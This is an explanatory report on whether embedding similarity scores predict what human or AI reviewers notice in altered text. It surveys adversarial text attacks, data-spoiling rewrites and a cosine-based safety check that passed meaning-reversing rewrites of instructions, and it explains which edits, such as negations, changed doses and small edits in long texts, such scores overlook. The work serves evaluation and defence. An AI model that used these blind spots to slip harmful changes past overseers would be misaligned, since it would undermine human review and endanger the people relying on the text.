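# Do embedding similarity scores predict what human and AI reviewers notice in altered text?

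## What it means to notice that a text was altered

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, a sentence or a whole document, arranged so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. Comparing the embeddings of two texts gives a similarity score, and researchers who deliberately alter text rely heavily on it. They may want to fool a spam filter or a sentiment classifier, spoil a text as training data, or test whether a reviewer will catch a planted error. When the altered text scores close to the original, they often call the change "subtle" or "imperceptible". Those words describe what a reader would notice, but the score is calculated without any reader. This report uses *overseer* to mean a person or AI model that reads a text to catch problems in it. It is an open question whether the score predicts what an overseer will notice.

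An invented care plan says, "Mrs Hale takes 5 mg of warfarin each evening with a large glass of water." Warfarin is a blood thinner, and too much of it causes bleeding. One edit replaces "large" with its thesaurus synonym "bulky", another changes "5 mg" to "8 mg", and a third misspells "warfarin" as "warfrin".

The misspelling doesn't change the meaning, "bulky" changes it slightly, and the new dose changes the one fact the line is there to record. The order reverses if we rank the changes by whether the line looks altered. The sentence with 8 mg looks ordinary, the bulky glass makes a reader pause, and the misspelling is obvious. Ranking the changes by harm gives a third order. "Bulky" harms nobody, the misspelling might do harm if a pharmacist searches the records for "warfarin" and misses Mrs Hale, and the wrong dose could put her in hospital.

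| Edit | Close in meaning | Looks untouched | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| "large" to "bulky" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "5 mg" to "8 mg" | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| "warfarin" to "warfrin" | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ranks run from 1 (most) to 3 (least). A single score ranks the three edits in one order, so it can match at most one of these columns.

### What a score might predict

*Meaning preservation* is the degree to which judges who see both versions of a text say that the two mean the same thing. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) measured it by showing judges the original and altered passages side by side, with the differing characters highlighted, and asking them to rate on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The wording of the question matters because people asked only how "similar" two sentences are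 tend to give high marks to any pair that shares most of its words, such as the sentences with Mrs Hale's two doses.

*Suspicion* is a reader's belief, without seeing the original, that someone or something has altered the text. To measure it, Morris and colleagues shuffled real and altered sentences from film reviews and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. They illustrate the idea with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing the opening to "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and the grammar, but anyone familiar with the English of the period will suspect a change. Suspicion also depends on the setting. A sentence that passes in a young child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

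*Localisation* means pointing to the words that changed. It is a stricter test than suspicion because a reader can flag the right text for the wrong reason. For example, a reader who distrusts the 8 mg line because "bulky" or "evening" sounds wrong has not identified the altered dose.

*Detection of a difference* means noticing, when comparing two versions of a text, that they are not identical. It doesn't require judging which version is better or whether the change matters.

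In practice, judgements about whether a text's meaning has changed do not always match judgements about whether the text was altered. Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text*, point out that transposing digits in a scientific measurement can destroy its meaning without anyone being able to tell, whereas random capital letters raise suspicion without changing the meaning. They collected 14,400 judgements on machine-edited sentences from scientific abstracts and Reddit, using six editing programs. In the meaning task, judges saw the original sentence and chose which of two edited versions better preserved its meaning. In the detection task, they saw only the surrounding passage and chose which of two versions read more like the work of a machine.

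One of the six programs replaced a few characters with look-alikes, such as a zero for the letter O. Its sentences did best of the six in the meaning comparisons, winning 79 percent on the abstracts and 88 percent on Reddit. But when the detection task paired those sentences with the untouched originals, judges chose the edited version as more natural at most 1 percent of the time. Sentences machine-translated into Portuguese and back won only 55 and 57 percent of their meaning comparisons, but judges chose them over the originals as more natural 21 percent of the time on the abstracts and 10 percent on Reddit. A researcher who used the meaning results to pick the subtlest program would have picked the one whose edits judges could almost always spot.

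### Review with and without the original

In *review with the original*, the overseer has the unaltered version to compare. An ordinary file-comparison program can find the differences without error, so the overseer only has to judge whether they matter. The changed dose is easy to catch here because "5" and "8" appear one above the other. The word "imperceptible" came from images, where a program can change a photograph's pixels too slightly for anyone to see, but Morris and colleagues observe that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable.

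In *review without the original*, the overseer has only the text and a sense of what such a text should look like. Misspellings and odd words stand out, but a wrong number in a fluent sentence does not, unless the overseer knows the patient's prescription or finds 5 mg on another page of the plan. An edit that is easy to catch in one condition may therefore be nearly impossible to catch in the other, so a result from one condition does not apply to the other.

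A similarity score may also fail to predict suspicion because it depends on both versions of a text, while the reader sees only one. Suppose the original care plan had specified 8 mg. The score would be 1, because nothing had changed, but the overseer would read the same sentence and have the same grounds for suspicion. The score could still correlate with suspicion if edits that move a text further from its original also tend to make it read badly. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between kinds of edit.

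### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The usual score is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings **u** and **v**, each a list of *n* numbers, it is

cos(**u**, **v**) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

where ‖**u**‖, the length of **u**, is the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ². One multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by both lengths. With embeddings of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 that they stand at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Because of the division, only direction counts. If both embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between them equals 2 − 2cos(**u**, **v**), so a small angle and a short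 distance come to the same thing.

Real embeddings are longer. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that much of this research uses, turns a sentence into 512 numbers. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) gives an example of a spam e-mail with two altered versions, which score 0.992 and 0.735 against the original.

Of the outcomes above, the similarity score is most naturally suited to predicting whether meaning was preserved. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) catalogued 68 small changes to text, from typos to paraphrases, and had an AI judge decide whether each altered text still meant the same as its original. Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts, where 1 would be identical ranking. Edit distance, which measures how much of the surface text changed, had a weaker correlation of −0.37. Tran therefore used edit distance, not cosine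 similarity, to check whether the surface text had changed. The 0.57 correlation is moderate, and the judge was a model, not a person, but the result indicates that the score is more closely related to meaning than to visible change.

### How a threshold came to stand for "imperceptible"

The link between similarity and perception developed in research on *adversarial text*, which is text altered to fool a classifier. Earlier work on images had shown that invisible changes to pixels could flip a classifier's output. To show the same for text, researchers had to limit how much the wording could change, since anyone can change how a classifier labels a film review by writing a different review. They settled on a *similarity threshold*, a score above which an altered text counts as close enough to its original.

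An early version appears in *TextBugger* (2018), an attack that alters characters and words. Almost 90 percent of its altered texts kept a similarity of 0.9 in one set of tests, and the paper took such results as evidence that the texts preserved good "utility". Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, then wrote the threshold into the definition of success for their attack, TextFooler. For a classifier *F* and an original text *X*, an altered text *X*′ is valid when

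*F*(*X*′) ≠ *F*(*X*) and Sim(*X*′, *X*) ≥ ε.

The altered text must change the classifier's answer while keeping its similarity to the original at or above a minimum, ε. TextFooler ranks the words of a text by how much removing each one changes the classifier's output. It then tries near-synonyms for the important words and discards any swap that takes the sentence's cosine similarity below ε.

This definition does not involve a reader noticing anything. Jin and colleagues reasonably describe the cosine as an approximation of semantic similarity, but their abstract describes adversarial examples as having "imperceptible alterations". Their human judges rated grammar, assigned a category to each text and compared its meaning with the original's, but nobody asked them whether a text looked altered. When TextFooler attacked BERT, a widely used language model, on news items, it changed 22 percent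 of the words on average and the mean similarity was 0.57, so it would be surprising if readers had noticed nothing.

The two-part definition became standard. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) gives it as background, along with the two usual ways of computing the similarity, from the embeddings of the swapped words or from those of the whole sentences. In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) stated the inference that others had left implicit, writing that semantic similarity is "vitally important to ensure that the modifications are imperceptible to human". They measured it as the cosine between sentence embeddings and also treated it as a sign that a text reads naturally.

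Their evaluation counted successful attacks, replaced words and similarity scores, and used no human readers. In their leading example, the method replaces the city in a business story's dateline, "NEW YORK (CNN/Money)", with "Empire State". It selects this over another successful swap because the similarity score is higher (0.9877 against 0.9724). In another example, the altered text is a question about why "president Dubyuh" got his master's degree. Some readers might miss these changes, but a score of 0.9877 is no reason to think so. That inference assumes that a high score means the meaning is unchanged, and that readers don't notice changes that preserve meaning. The misspelling "warfrin" contradicts the second assumption, because readers can understand the word and still notice the error.

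Other researchers asked about similarity and alteration separately. For *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), crowd workers labeled each text, judged its similarity to the original, and judged how likely it was that a machine had replaced some of the words. They also rated the similarity of pairs of identical texts, which shows how high a rating to expect when nothing has changed.

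The 0.90 threshold is still in use. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) studies statements rewritten to mislead lie detection. It describes cosine similarity as the typical test of preserved meaning and notes that too low a score can make a rewrite invalid. About 66 percent of the rewrites aimed at human judges and 91 percent of those aimed at a model reached 0.90. The study concluded that the deviations were "rather minimal".

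More recent work at least measures naturalness separately. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) rewrite text so that models trained on it perform worse. They set a threshold of 0.9 for similarity and a separate one based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Three people and three AI models rated the results for "stealthiness" on a three-point scale. An older method with an average similarity of 0.97 scored 2.25, while TextCloak, at 0.95, scored 2.82, close to the 2.92 for untouched text. Adding five random tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of a text also left the similarity at 0.97, but the raters did not score that method.

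These figures rule out treating a difference in similarity between 0.95 and 0.97 as a difference in how well an edit is hidden. They do not show that higher similarity goes with edits that are easier to notice, because a third method had both the lowest similarity of the rated methods, 0.87, and the worst stealthiness, 1.35. Zhao and colleagues' raters could also see the clean text, so their ratings do not measure suspicion in the sense used here.

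### Hits, false alarms and d′

Measuring suspicion takes two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of altered texts that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of unaltered texts that the same reviewer flags. Suppose Ana and Ben each review 100 altered and 100 unaltered texts without seeing the originals. Ana flags 80 of the altered texts and 60 of the unaltered ones, while Ben flags 50 and 5. Ana's hit rate is higher, but it is misleading on its own because she flags most texts, altered or not. A reviewer could reach a hit rate of 100 percent by flagging every text without reading it.

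Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, combines the two rates into one measure, *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Ana's d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. Ben's is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64, nearly three times as high. A reviewer who flags the same share of altered and unaltered texts has a d′ of 0, whatever that share is.

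The formula assumes that every text seems odd to the reader to some degree, that altered texts seem odder on average, and that the reader flags any text whose oddness exceeds a personal cut-off. If the oddness of altered and unaltered texts follows two bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but not d′. For example, if Ana flagged texts as sparingly as Ben and raised only 5 false alarms, she would catch about 15 of the 100 altered texts.

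False alarms matter more when alterations are rare. If 100 of 10,000 documents were altered, Ana would correctly flag 80 documents and wrongly flag 5,940, while Ben would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 495.

Published counts allow the same calculation. When Morris and colleagues tested sentences that TextFooler had altered, judges called them computer-altered in 570 of 1,000 judgments, and said the same of original sentences in 186 of 1,000. The 57 percent hit rate is only slightly higher than random guessing would produce, but guessing would also have flagged half of the originals, and these judges flagged fewer than a fifth. Their d′ is about 1.07, so the alterations were clearly noticeable, even though 43 percent of the verdicts on altered sentences were "real".

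The claim that similarity scores predict noticing can be tested by comparing pairs of edits with different scores. The score fails to predict noticing for a given overseer and task if, over many pairs, the overseer notices the lower-scoring edit no more often than the higher-scoring one. The test must specify the task, which of the outcomes defined above counts as noticing, and which kind of reader or which model is the overseer. If the same overseer reads both edits in one shuffled pile, the false-alarm rate is the same for both, so their hit rates can be compared directly. Otherwise the comparison needs d′.

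## How a similarity score is computed and which edits it overlooks

An *encoder* is a model that turns text into an embedding. It first splits the sentence about Mrs Hale's warfarin into tokens. A common word such as "glass" usually becomes one token, while a rare one such as "warfarin" may become two or three. The encoder then looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and this vector is the same wherever the token occurs. Successive neural-network layers adjust each vector using the others in the text, so "glass" ends up with a different vector in "a glass of water" than in "a pane of glass". The results are *contextual vectors*, one for each token.

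*Pooling* reduces these to a single vector. The simplest method takes their average. Some encoders use the vector of a special token at the start of the text. Others, especially those built from large language models, use the last token's vector, because these models process text from left to right and only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. An encoder turns a ten-word note and a two-thousand-word report into lists of the same length. For the 24 encoders that Opitz and Michail (2026) tested in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, that length ranges from 384 to 4,096 numbers. The last step is to take the cosine between two such lists.

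Averaging only the starting vectors would discard word order. "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" contain the same tokens, so their averages would be identical and their cosine exactly 1. The contextual layers can give the two sentences different embeddings, but how different depends on the encoder's training.

### What training brings together

Most encoders begin as language models that learn to predict words from the words around them. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this training puts antonyms near each other because they appear in the same contexts. For example, almost any sentence about a good film could also be written about a bad one. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the same reason for the high similarity between "I go to school" and "I do not go to school".

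Developers then usually adapt the model by *contrastive training*. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase or a question and its answer. They adjust the encoder so that each text lies closer to its partner than to the other texts in the same batch. For a text **a** with partner **p**, a common version of the quantity they minimise is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(**a**, **p**)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(**a**, **x**)/τ) ],

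where the sum runs over **p** and all the other texts **x** in the batch. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how much a small difference in cosine counts.

Those other texts are mostly about different subjects. If Mrs Hale's sentence shares a batch with a recipe and a football report, the encoder can match it to its partner by topic alone. Training doesn't push "5 mg" away from "8 mg" unless the developers supply such a pair as one to keep apart. Opitz and Michail suspect this is why encoders represent quantities poorly.

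The usual tests of encoders do little to correct this. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) examines the rating scale behind the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) Benchmark, a standard collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, two sentences that merely share a topic score 0.2, and two that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information score 0.6. The scale has no separate rule for negation, so an encoder that puts "The horse is white" close to "The horse is not white" can still do well on the benchmark.

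This behaviour is sensible for a search engine. Someone who searches a ward's records for warfarin doses wants every page about them, whatever the dose. It becomes a problem when a researcher takes the same score as evidence that an edit changed nothing important.

### One changed sentence in a longer text

Pooling causes a separate problem, which a simplified model shows. Suppose a document's vector is the sum of *n* sentence vectors, each of length 1, and any two of them have cosine *c*. (Averaging instead of summing changes the vector's length but not its direction, so the cosine between documents is the same.) Someone replaces one sentence with another whose vector has cosine *r* with the old one and still has cosine *c* with each of the remaining ones.

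The squared length of the document vector is the sum of all the products between its sentence vectors. Each sentence multiplied by itself gives 1, and the *n*(*n* − 1) products between different sentences give *c* each, for a total of *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*. The edited document has the same length. Multiplying the old document vector by the new one gives the same total again, except that one of the 1s has become *r*. Dividing by the squared length gives

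document score = 1 − (1 − *r*) / (*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*).

With *c* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, a fairly drastic replacement, the score is 0.50 for a text of one sentence, 0.95 for five sentences and 0.996 for twenty. Doubling the length of an already long text cuts the drop from 1 to about a quarter of its size, because the sentence embeddings point partly in the same direction.

Replacing one sentence in a twenty-sentence text leaves the similarity score at 0.995, even if the new sentence is no more related to the old one than the rest of the document is (*r* = 0.3). A text could score that high after someone deleted the sentence about warfarin and wrote one about visiting hours.

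Real encoders only approximate this. They usually process the whole text at once, so a new sentence also changes the contextual vectors of its neighbours. Long sentences also count for more in an average because they contain more tokens. But the general effect is well known. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) observes that a single word swap moves the score less as the input grows. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack limits the problem by comparing only a 15-word window around each swap, while Morris compared entire texts.

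Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *ALEE*, a test of 14 recent encoders in more than 275 languages. They changed the meaning of one sentence in an English text and checked whether a translation of the original scored closer to the original than to the altered version. Accuracy was 15 to 16 percent lower on average for paragraphs than for single sentences, although the paragraphs also had only one altered sentence. A translation never matches its source perfectly, and in a paragraph those small mismatches can outweigh the effect of the edit. Dilution alone would not cause errors, because the altered version would still score slightly lower than the original.

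### Reversals that score higher than paraphrases

In an example from Cao, human raters gave the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96. Cao then negated the headline. One encoder scored the paraphrase's similarity to the headline at 0.82 and the negation's at 0.94. Eight of the nine encoders compared scored the negation higher, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

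The headline is an unusually bad case. Across the benchmark pairs that people rated above 0.8, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its near-paraphrase 23 percent of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the figure was 52 percent. Negating a sentence therefore lowers its similarity score about as much as rewording it with some loss of detail.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of edit across 29 encoders. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph in one specified way and turns it back into a sentence. The researchers then counted how often the altered sentence scored at least as high against the original as a real paraphrase did. This happened in 31 percent of cases for replacing a word with its antonym, 29 percent for negation, 21 percent for swapping the roles of two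 participants (as with the snake and the tiger), 10 percent for removing a detail and 9 percent for substituting a more general word.

The order of difficulty varies between tests. In *ALEE*, which uses four of the same kinds of edit, negation was the easiest to tell from the original, and substituting a more general word was about as hard to detect as antonyms and role swaps. One test compares the altered sentence with a paraphrase and the other with a translation, and they filter their examples differently. Neither gives a reliable ranking of which edits are hardest to detect, but both find errors on every kind of edit they share.

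Similarity scores are worse at picking up changes to numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. The right answer scored higher 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56 percent and older types 51 percent. With four-digit whole numbers, the average was no better than chance.

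That test requires a small inference, so failing it does not prove that the score ignores the number. Opitz and Michail tested numbers more directly and found that the score responds largely to how they are written. In the two encoders they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". For 19 of the 24 encoders, similarity between numbers followed shared characters or tokens more than numerical closeness. With Google's EmbeddingGemma, its rank correlation was 0.52 with character similarity and 0.03 with numerical closeness. The encoders also often failed to match number words with digits, so rewriting "5 mg" as "five milligrams" could plausibly lower the score more than changing it to "8 mg".

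None of these tests isolates changes to proper names. Role swaps come closest, since they change who did something while keeping nearly every word. The "Empire State" dateline from Yang and colleagues had a changed name and still scored high, but it is a single example.

### Is the fault in the encoder or in the comparison?

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a working safety check built on cosine similarity. The check compared an instruction with a rewritten version and raised an alarm if the score fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug", and scored 0.96. By the dilution formula, the same reversal in a twenty-sentence protocol would score about 0.9997.

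Moving the cut-off would not have fixed the check, because the broken rewrites scored between 0.83 and 0.9997 and the 15 faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. Frias reports the overlap as an *AUC*, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores above a randomly chosen broken one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means that broken rewrites tend to score higher than faithful ones. On two sets of examples, the AUC was 0.43 and 0.44 for negations, 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities, and 0.00 and 0.13 for weakening "must" to "should".

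Frias traces this to how people write. They reverse an instruction by swapping or inserting a word or two, but they use mostly new words to restate it faithfully. In these examples, a typical reversal kept 72 percent word overlap with the original, while a full restatement kept only 6 percent. A score that tracks wording will rank the reversal as closer to the original.

Frias got different results from a fairer test, in which reversals and paraphrases had the same word overlap with the original. The two best encoders separated reversals from paraphrases with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, while the encoder in the audited check stayed near chance. Across all the encoders, the reversal moved the embedding further than the paraphrase in 29 of 36 comparisons. The test was small, with ten pairs in each condition, one annotator and one language model generating the texts, but it is good evidence against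 the common claim that embeddings cannot represent negation at all.

However, it doesn't help much with altered text. Someone who plants an error or attacks a classifier usually changes only a few words, so the altered text keeps nearly all of the original wording whether or not it keeps the meaning. The matched comparison shows that some encoders hold the relevant information, and the unmatched comparison shows how the score behaves in practice.

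Reweighting the numbers in an embedding has helped more with negation than with quantities. Cao left the encoders unchanged and gave more weight to the numbers that best separated paraphrases from negations, which improved results significantly. Opitz and Michail tried a comparable reweighting for quantities, but the average rank correlation with true physical distance rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. The embeddings may not contain the quantity information, or at least not in a form that reweighting can recover.

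### Why a cut-off for one encoder means little for another

A similarity threshold is reliable only if a given score means the same thing everywhere. Tacheny (2026) tested this in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* with six widely used encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark. The average human rating of pairs that scored near 0.8 ranged from 0.189 to 0.763, depending on the encoder. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 percent of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5 percent with another. Human ratings met the same threshold for 24.5 percent of the pairs.

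The encoders ranked the pairs almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with the human ratings, but their scores fall in different ranges. Each encoder crowds its embeddings into a narrow part of the space, so even unrelated texts get a high cosine. How high depends on training, partly on the temperature τ in the contrastive loss. E5, one of the most crowded encoders, was trained with τ = 0.01. At that setting, raising a text's cosine by only 0.05 multiplies its term in the loss's sum by about 150, so the encoder can separate matching texts from unrelated ones even when both score high.

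Studies of program code and idioms also found that a similarity threshold chosen for one encoder may not suit another. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) reports that a score of 0.71 indicates a strong match between pieces of code with one encoder, while the equivalent score with another is about 0.92. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), which pairs idioms across languages, two encoders' rankings of 18,785 pairs were similar (a rank correlation of 0.78), but the number of pairs that passed any given threshold differed greatly between them.

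The effect of a threshold depends on text length, even when the encoder stays the same. In the dilution example, with *c* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, replacing a sentence gives 0.896 in a text of three sentences and 0.934 in a text of four, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject the edit in the shorter text and accept it in the longer one. Frias also found that the best threshold for separating faithful from unfaithful rewrites differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between rewrites that shared many words with the original and those that shared few.

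*Calibration* fixes part of this. For each encoder, Tacheny fitted a rising curve that converts a cosine score into the average human rating of pairs with that score. When pairs were accepted at a converted score of 0.8 or above, people had also rated 79 to 86 percent of them at 0.8 or above, depending on the encoder. With raw scores, the range was 29 to 73 percent. Calibration doesn't remove any of the blind spots, because it cannot change the order of two pairs. If a reversal scored higher than a paraphrase before calibration, it still does afterwards.

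The converted scores also failed to match human ratings on two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions. Average errors were 0.06 to 0.14, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 on the original benchmark. Tacheny thinks the instructions are the most likely cause but could not separate their effect from that of the different sentences. Either way, anyone who wants a meaningful cut-off for care plans would need raters to judge care plans on the same question the cut-off will be used to decide.

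### Can the cosine be arbitrary?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection. It studies matrix factorisation, a method behind many recommender systems. The method gives each user and each item a vector, and trains the vectors so that the dot product of a user's and an item's (the sum of their products, number by number) predicts how much the user will like the item. Training doesn't use cosine similarity, but practitioners often use it afterwards to find similar items.

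For example, two films might have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user the vector (2, 1). The predictions are then 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Dividing each film's second number by 10 and multiplying the user's by 10 changes the films to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the user to (2, 10). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine is now 0.98. Steck and colleagues prove that one common training objective has the same value for all such solutions, so the cosines depend on which one the fitting happens to reach. Another common objective, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, determines the cosines uniquely. Steck and colleagues say it is an open question whether the resulting values are useful.

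The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues do not demonstrate similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they expect them because training these networks combines several methods that each rescale the vectors in ways that are hard to trace.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from applying cosine similarity to vectors that were not trained for it. If training forces every vector to have length 1, the coordinates cannot be rescaled freely, because stretching one would change the vectors' lengths. Contrastive training normally uses such vectors. Bouhsine concedes that the warning holds for recommender systems of the kind Steck and colleagues studied, and for any model whose users normalize the vectors to length 1 only after training.

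The published proof of this has a gap. In the example, if the two films' vectors are scaled to length 1, and their first numbers are then multiplied by √1.5 and their second by √0.5, both still have length 1 but their cosine changes from 0 to 0.5. Such coincidences don't occur with many vectors pointing in varied directions, as in any realistic collection of texts, so the reply still holds. Steck and colleagues' result is therefore a weak reason to distrust the sentence encoders in common use, most of which were trained by comparing cosines.

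But Bouhsine goes further, saying that the scores of such encoders "reflect genuine semantic relationships". Fixing the angle between two sentences does not settle what the angle measures. Tacheny's results show that different encoders can scale the angle very differently, and Frias's show that it can closely follow shared wording.

### What other measures register

Several other measures could replace or supplement cosine similarity. They respond to different edits, and most also require the unaltered text.

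| Measure | Responds mainly to | Tends to miss | Needs the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of whole-text embeddings | New topic, extensive rewording | Reversals and changed numbers, small edits in long texts | Yes |
| Edit distance | Amount of text changed | Whether the change matters | Yes |
| chrF | Character sequences lost or added | Whether the change matters | Yes |
| BERTScore | Tokens with no close counterpart | Swaps between words that people use alike | Yes |
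| Entailment model | Claims contradicted, added or lost | Misspellings, awkward wording | Yes |
| Surprisal | Misspellings, odd word choices | Fluent false statements | No |

*Edit distance* counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Counted in characters, the changed dose (the most dangerous change) and the misspelling "warfrin" (the most visible) are each one edit away from Mrs Hale's original sentence, while "bulky" is five away.

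*chrF*, a measure developed for judging machine translations, counts the character sequences that two texts share, usually those from one to six characters long. It combines the share of the new text's sequences that also occur in the original with the share of the original's sequences that survive in the new text. Changing any one character affects at most 21 of these sequences. chrF penalizes moving a phrase less than edit distance does, because most of the phrase's sequences move with it.

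*BERTScore* compares individual tokens instead of pooling them into one vector. It matches each token in one text to the token in the other with the most similar contextual vector, then averages the similarities of these matches. It repeats this in the other direction and combines the two averages. One bad match lowers the average by an amount inversely proportional to the text's length, so dilution still occurs, though more slowly than in the formula for sentence vectors. The contextual vectors come from a language model, so antonyms still tend to have similar vectors.

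Morris compared BERTScore with the cosine similarity of Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings. On ordinary pairs of Quora questions, the sentence encoder was better at telling paraphrases from other pairs, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.76. On pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, BERTScore did better, with 0.66 against 0.61, though neither did well. For each measure, Morris then tried to replace three words in each sentence with antonyms while keeping the score high. The sentence encoder resisted this better in all nine comparisons, some by a very small margin. Morris guesses that BERTScore is the better measure for changes of one or two words and the sentence encoder for larger ones.

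An *entailment model* reads two texts together and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If each implies the other, they mean the same. In one of Morris's examples, changing "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down" left a cosine of 0.93, but an entailment model correctly judged that the new sentence contradicted a description of two bearded men sitting side by side. Li and colleagues used such a model to discard failed edits, and their two human annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100 percent of a sample of the edits it passed. Because the sample included only edits that passed, this check reveals little about those the model may have rejected by mistake. Frias found that an entailment model separated faithful from broken rewrites with an AUC of 0.83 on one set of examples but only 0.53 on a second, separately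 written set.

*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a word in its context. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. "Warfrin" and "bulky" should both have high surprisal in Mrs Hale's care plan. The figure 8 should have hardly more than 5 would, unless the dose appears elsewhere in the model's input.

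Researchers often use surprisal as a comparison. Morris rejected any substitute word whose log-probability was more than 2.0 below that of the word it replaced, a test that requires the original text. The surprisal of the altered text alone is the only measure in the table that an overseer could calculate without the original.

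## What readers notice when a word changes

The measures above start from the text, but psychologists have tested readers directly by changing a word and counting how many people notice. Many of their experiments also vary how similar the new word is to the old one, usually as rated by people instead of by embeddings. This makes them a generous test of the idea behind similarity scores, because if people's ratings only partly predict noticing, a score that approximates those ratings is unlikely to do better.

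### Reading a passage twice

People can miss a large change to a picture if a brief interruption separates the two versions, an effect psychologists call *change blindness*. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004) used the same method with text. Readers saw a short passage, then a blank screen, then the passage again, sometimes with one word changed. They had to identify any changed word. This task lies between review with the original and review without it, because the readers had seen the original but could compare the new version only with their memory of it.

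One passage describes friends in a pub and ends, "It was Jamie who really liked the cider, apparently." On the second showing, "cider" was replaced with either a close word, "beer", or a distant one, "music". Other readers saw the ending "What Jamie really liked was the cider, apparently." Both endings report the same fact, but they differ in *linguistic focus*, the part of a sentence that its wording emphasizes. The focus is on Jamie in the first ending and on the cider in the second. Linguists call both forms *cleft constructions*, because they split a plain statement in two to single out one part.

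A second experiment kept the critical sentence the same and shifted its focus by changing the sentence before it. "In fact, the man with the hat was arrested" followed a sentence about either which man got into trouble or what was going on that night. The hat matters more in the first case because it identifies the man. When the text was shown again, the word "hat" was replaced with "cap" or "dog".

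In both experiments, readers noticed distant replacements more often than close ones, and focus helped them notice the close ones. Sturt and colleagues explain this by how much detail readers remember. A reader who isn't concentrating on the cider may remember only that Jamie liked some drink, which fits "beer" but not "music". This explanation fits *good-enough processing*, the view that readers represent a text only in as much detail as their task requires.

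*Enhancement and suppression effects resulting from information structuring in sentences* (Sanford, Price and Sanford, 2009) gives full detection rates for a spoken version of the task. Ninety students heard 80 short passages twice, first in a man's voice and then in a woman's, so they could not rely on the sound of the recording. In one passage, Simon comes back from a swim and sits down on a chair, which becomes a seat or a rock in the second reading. "What Simon sat down on was the chair" puts the chair in focus, "It was Simon who sat down on the chair" takes it out of focus, and "Simon sat down on the chair" is neutral.

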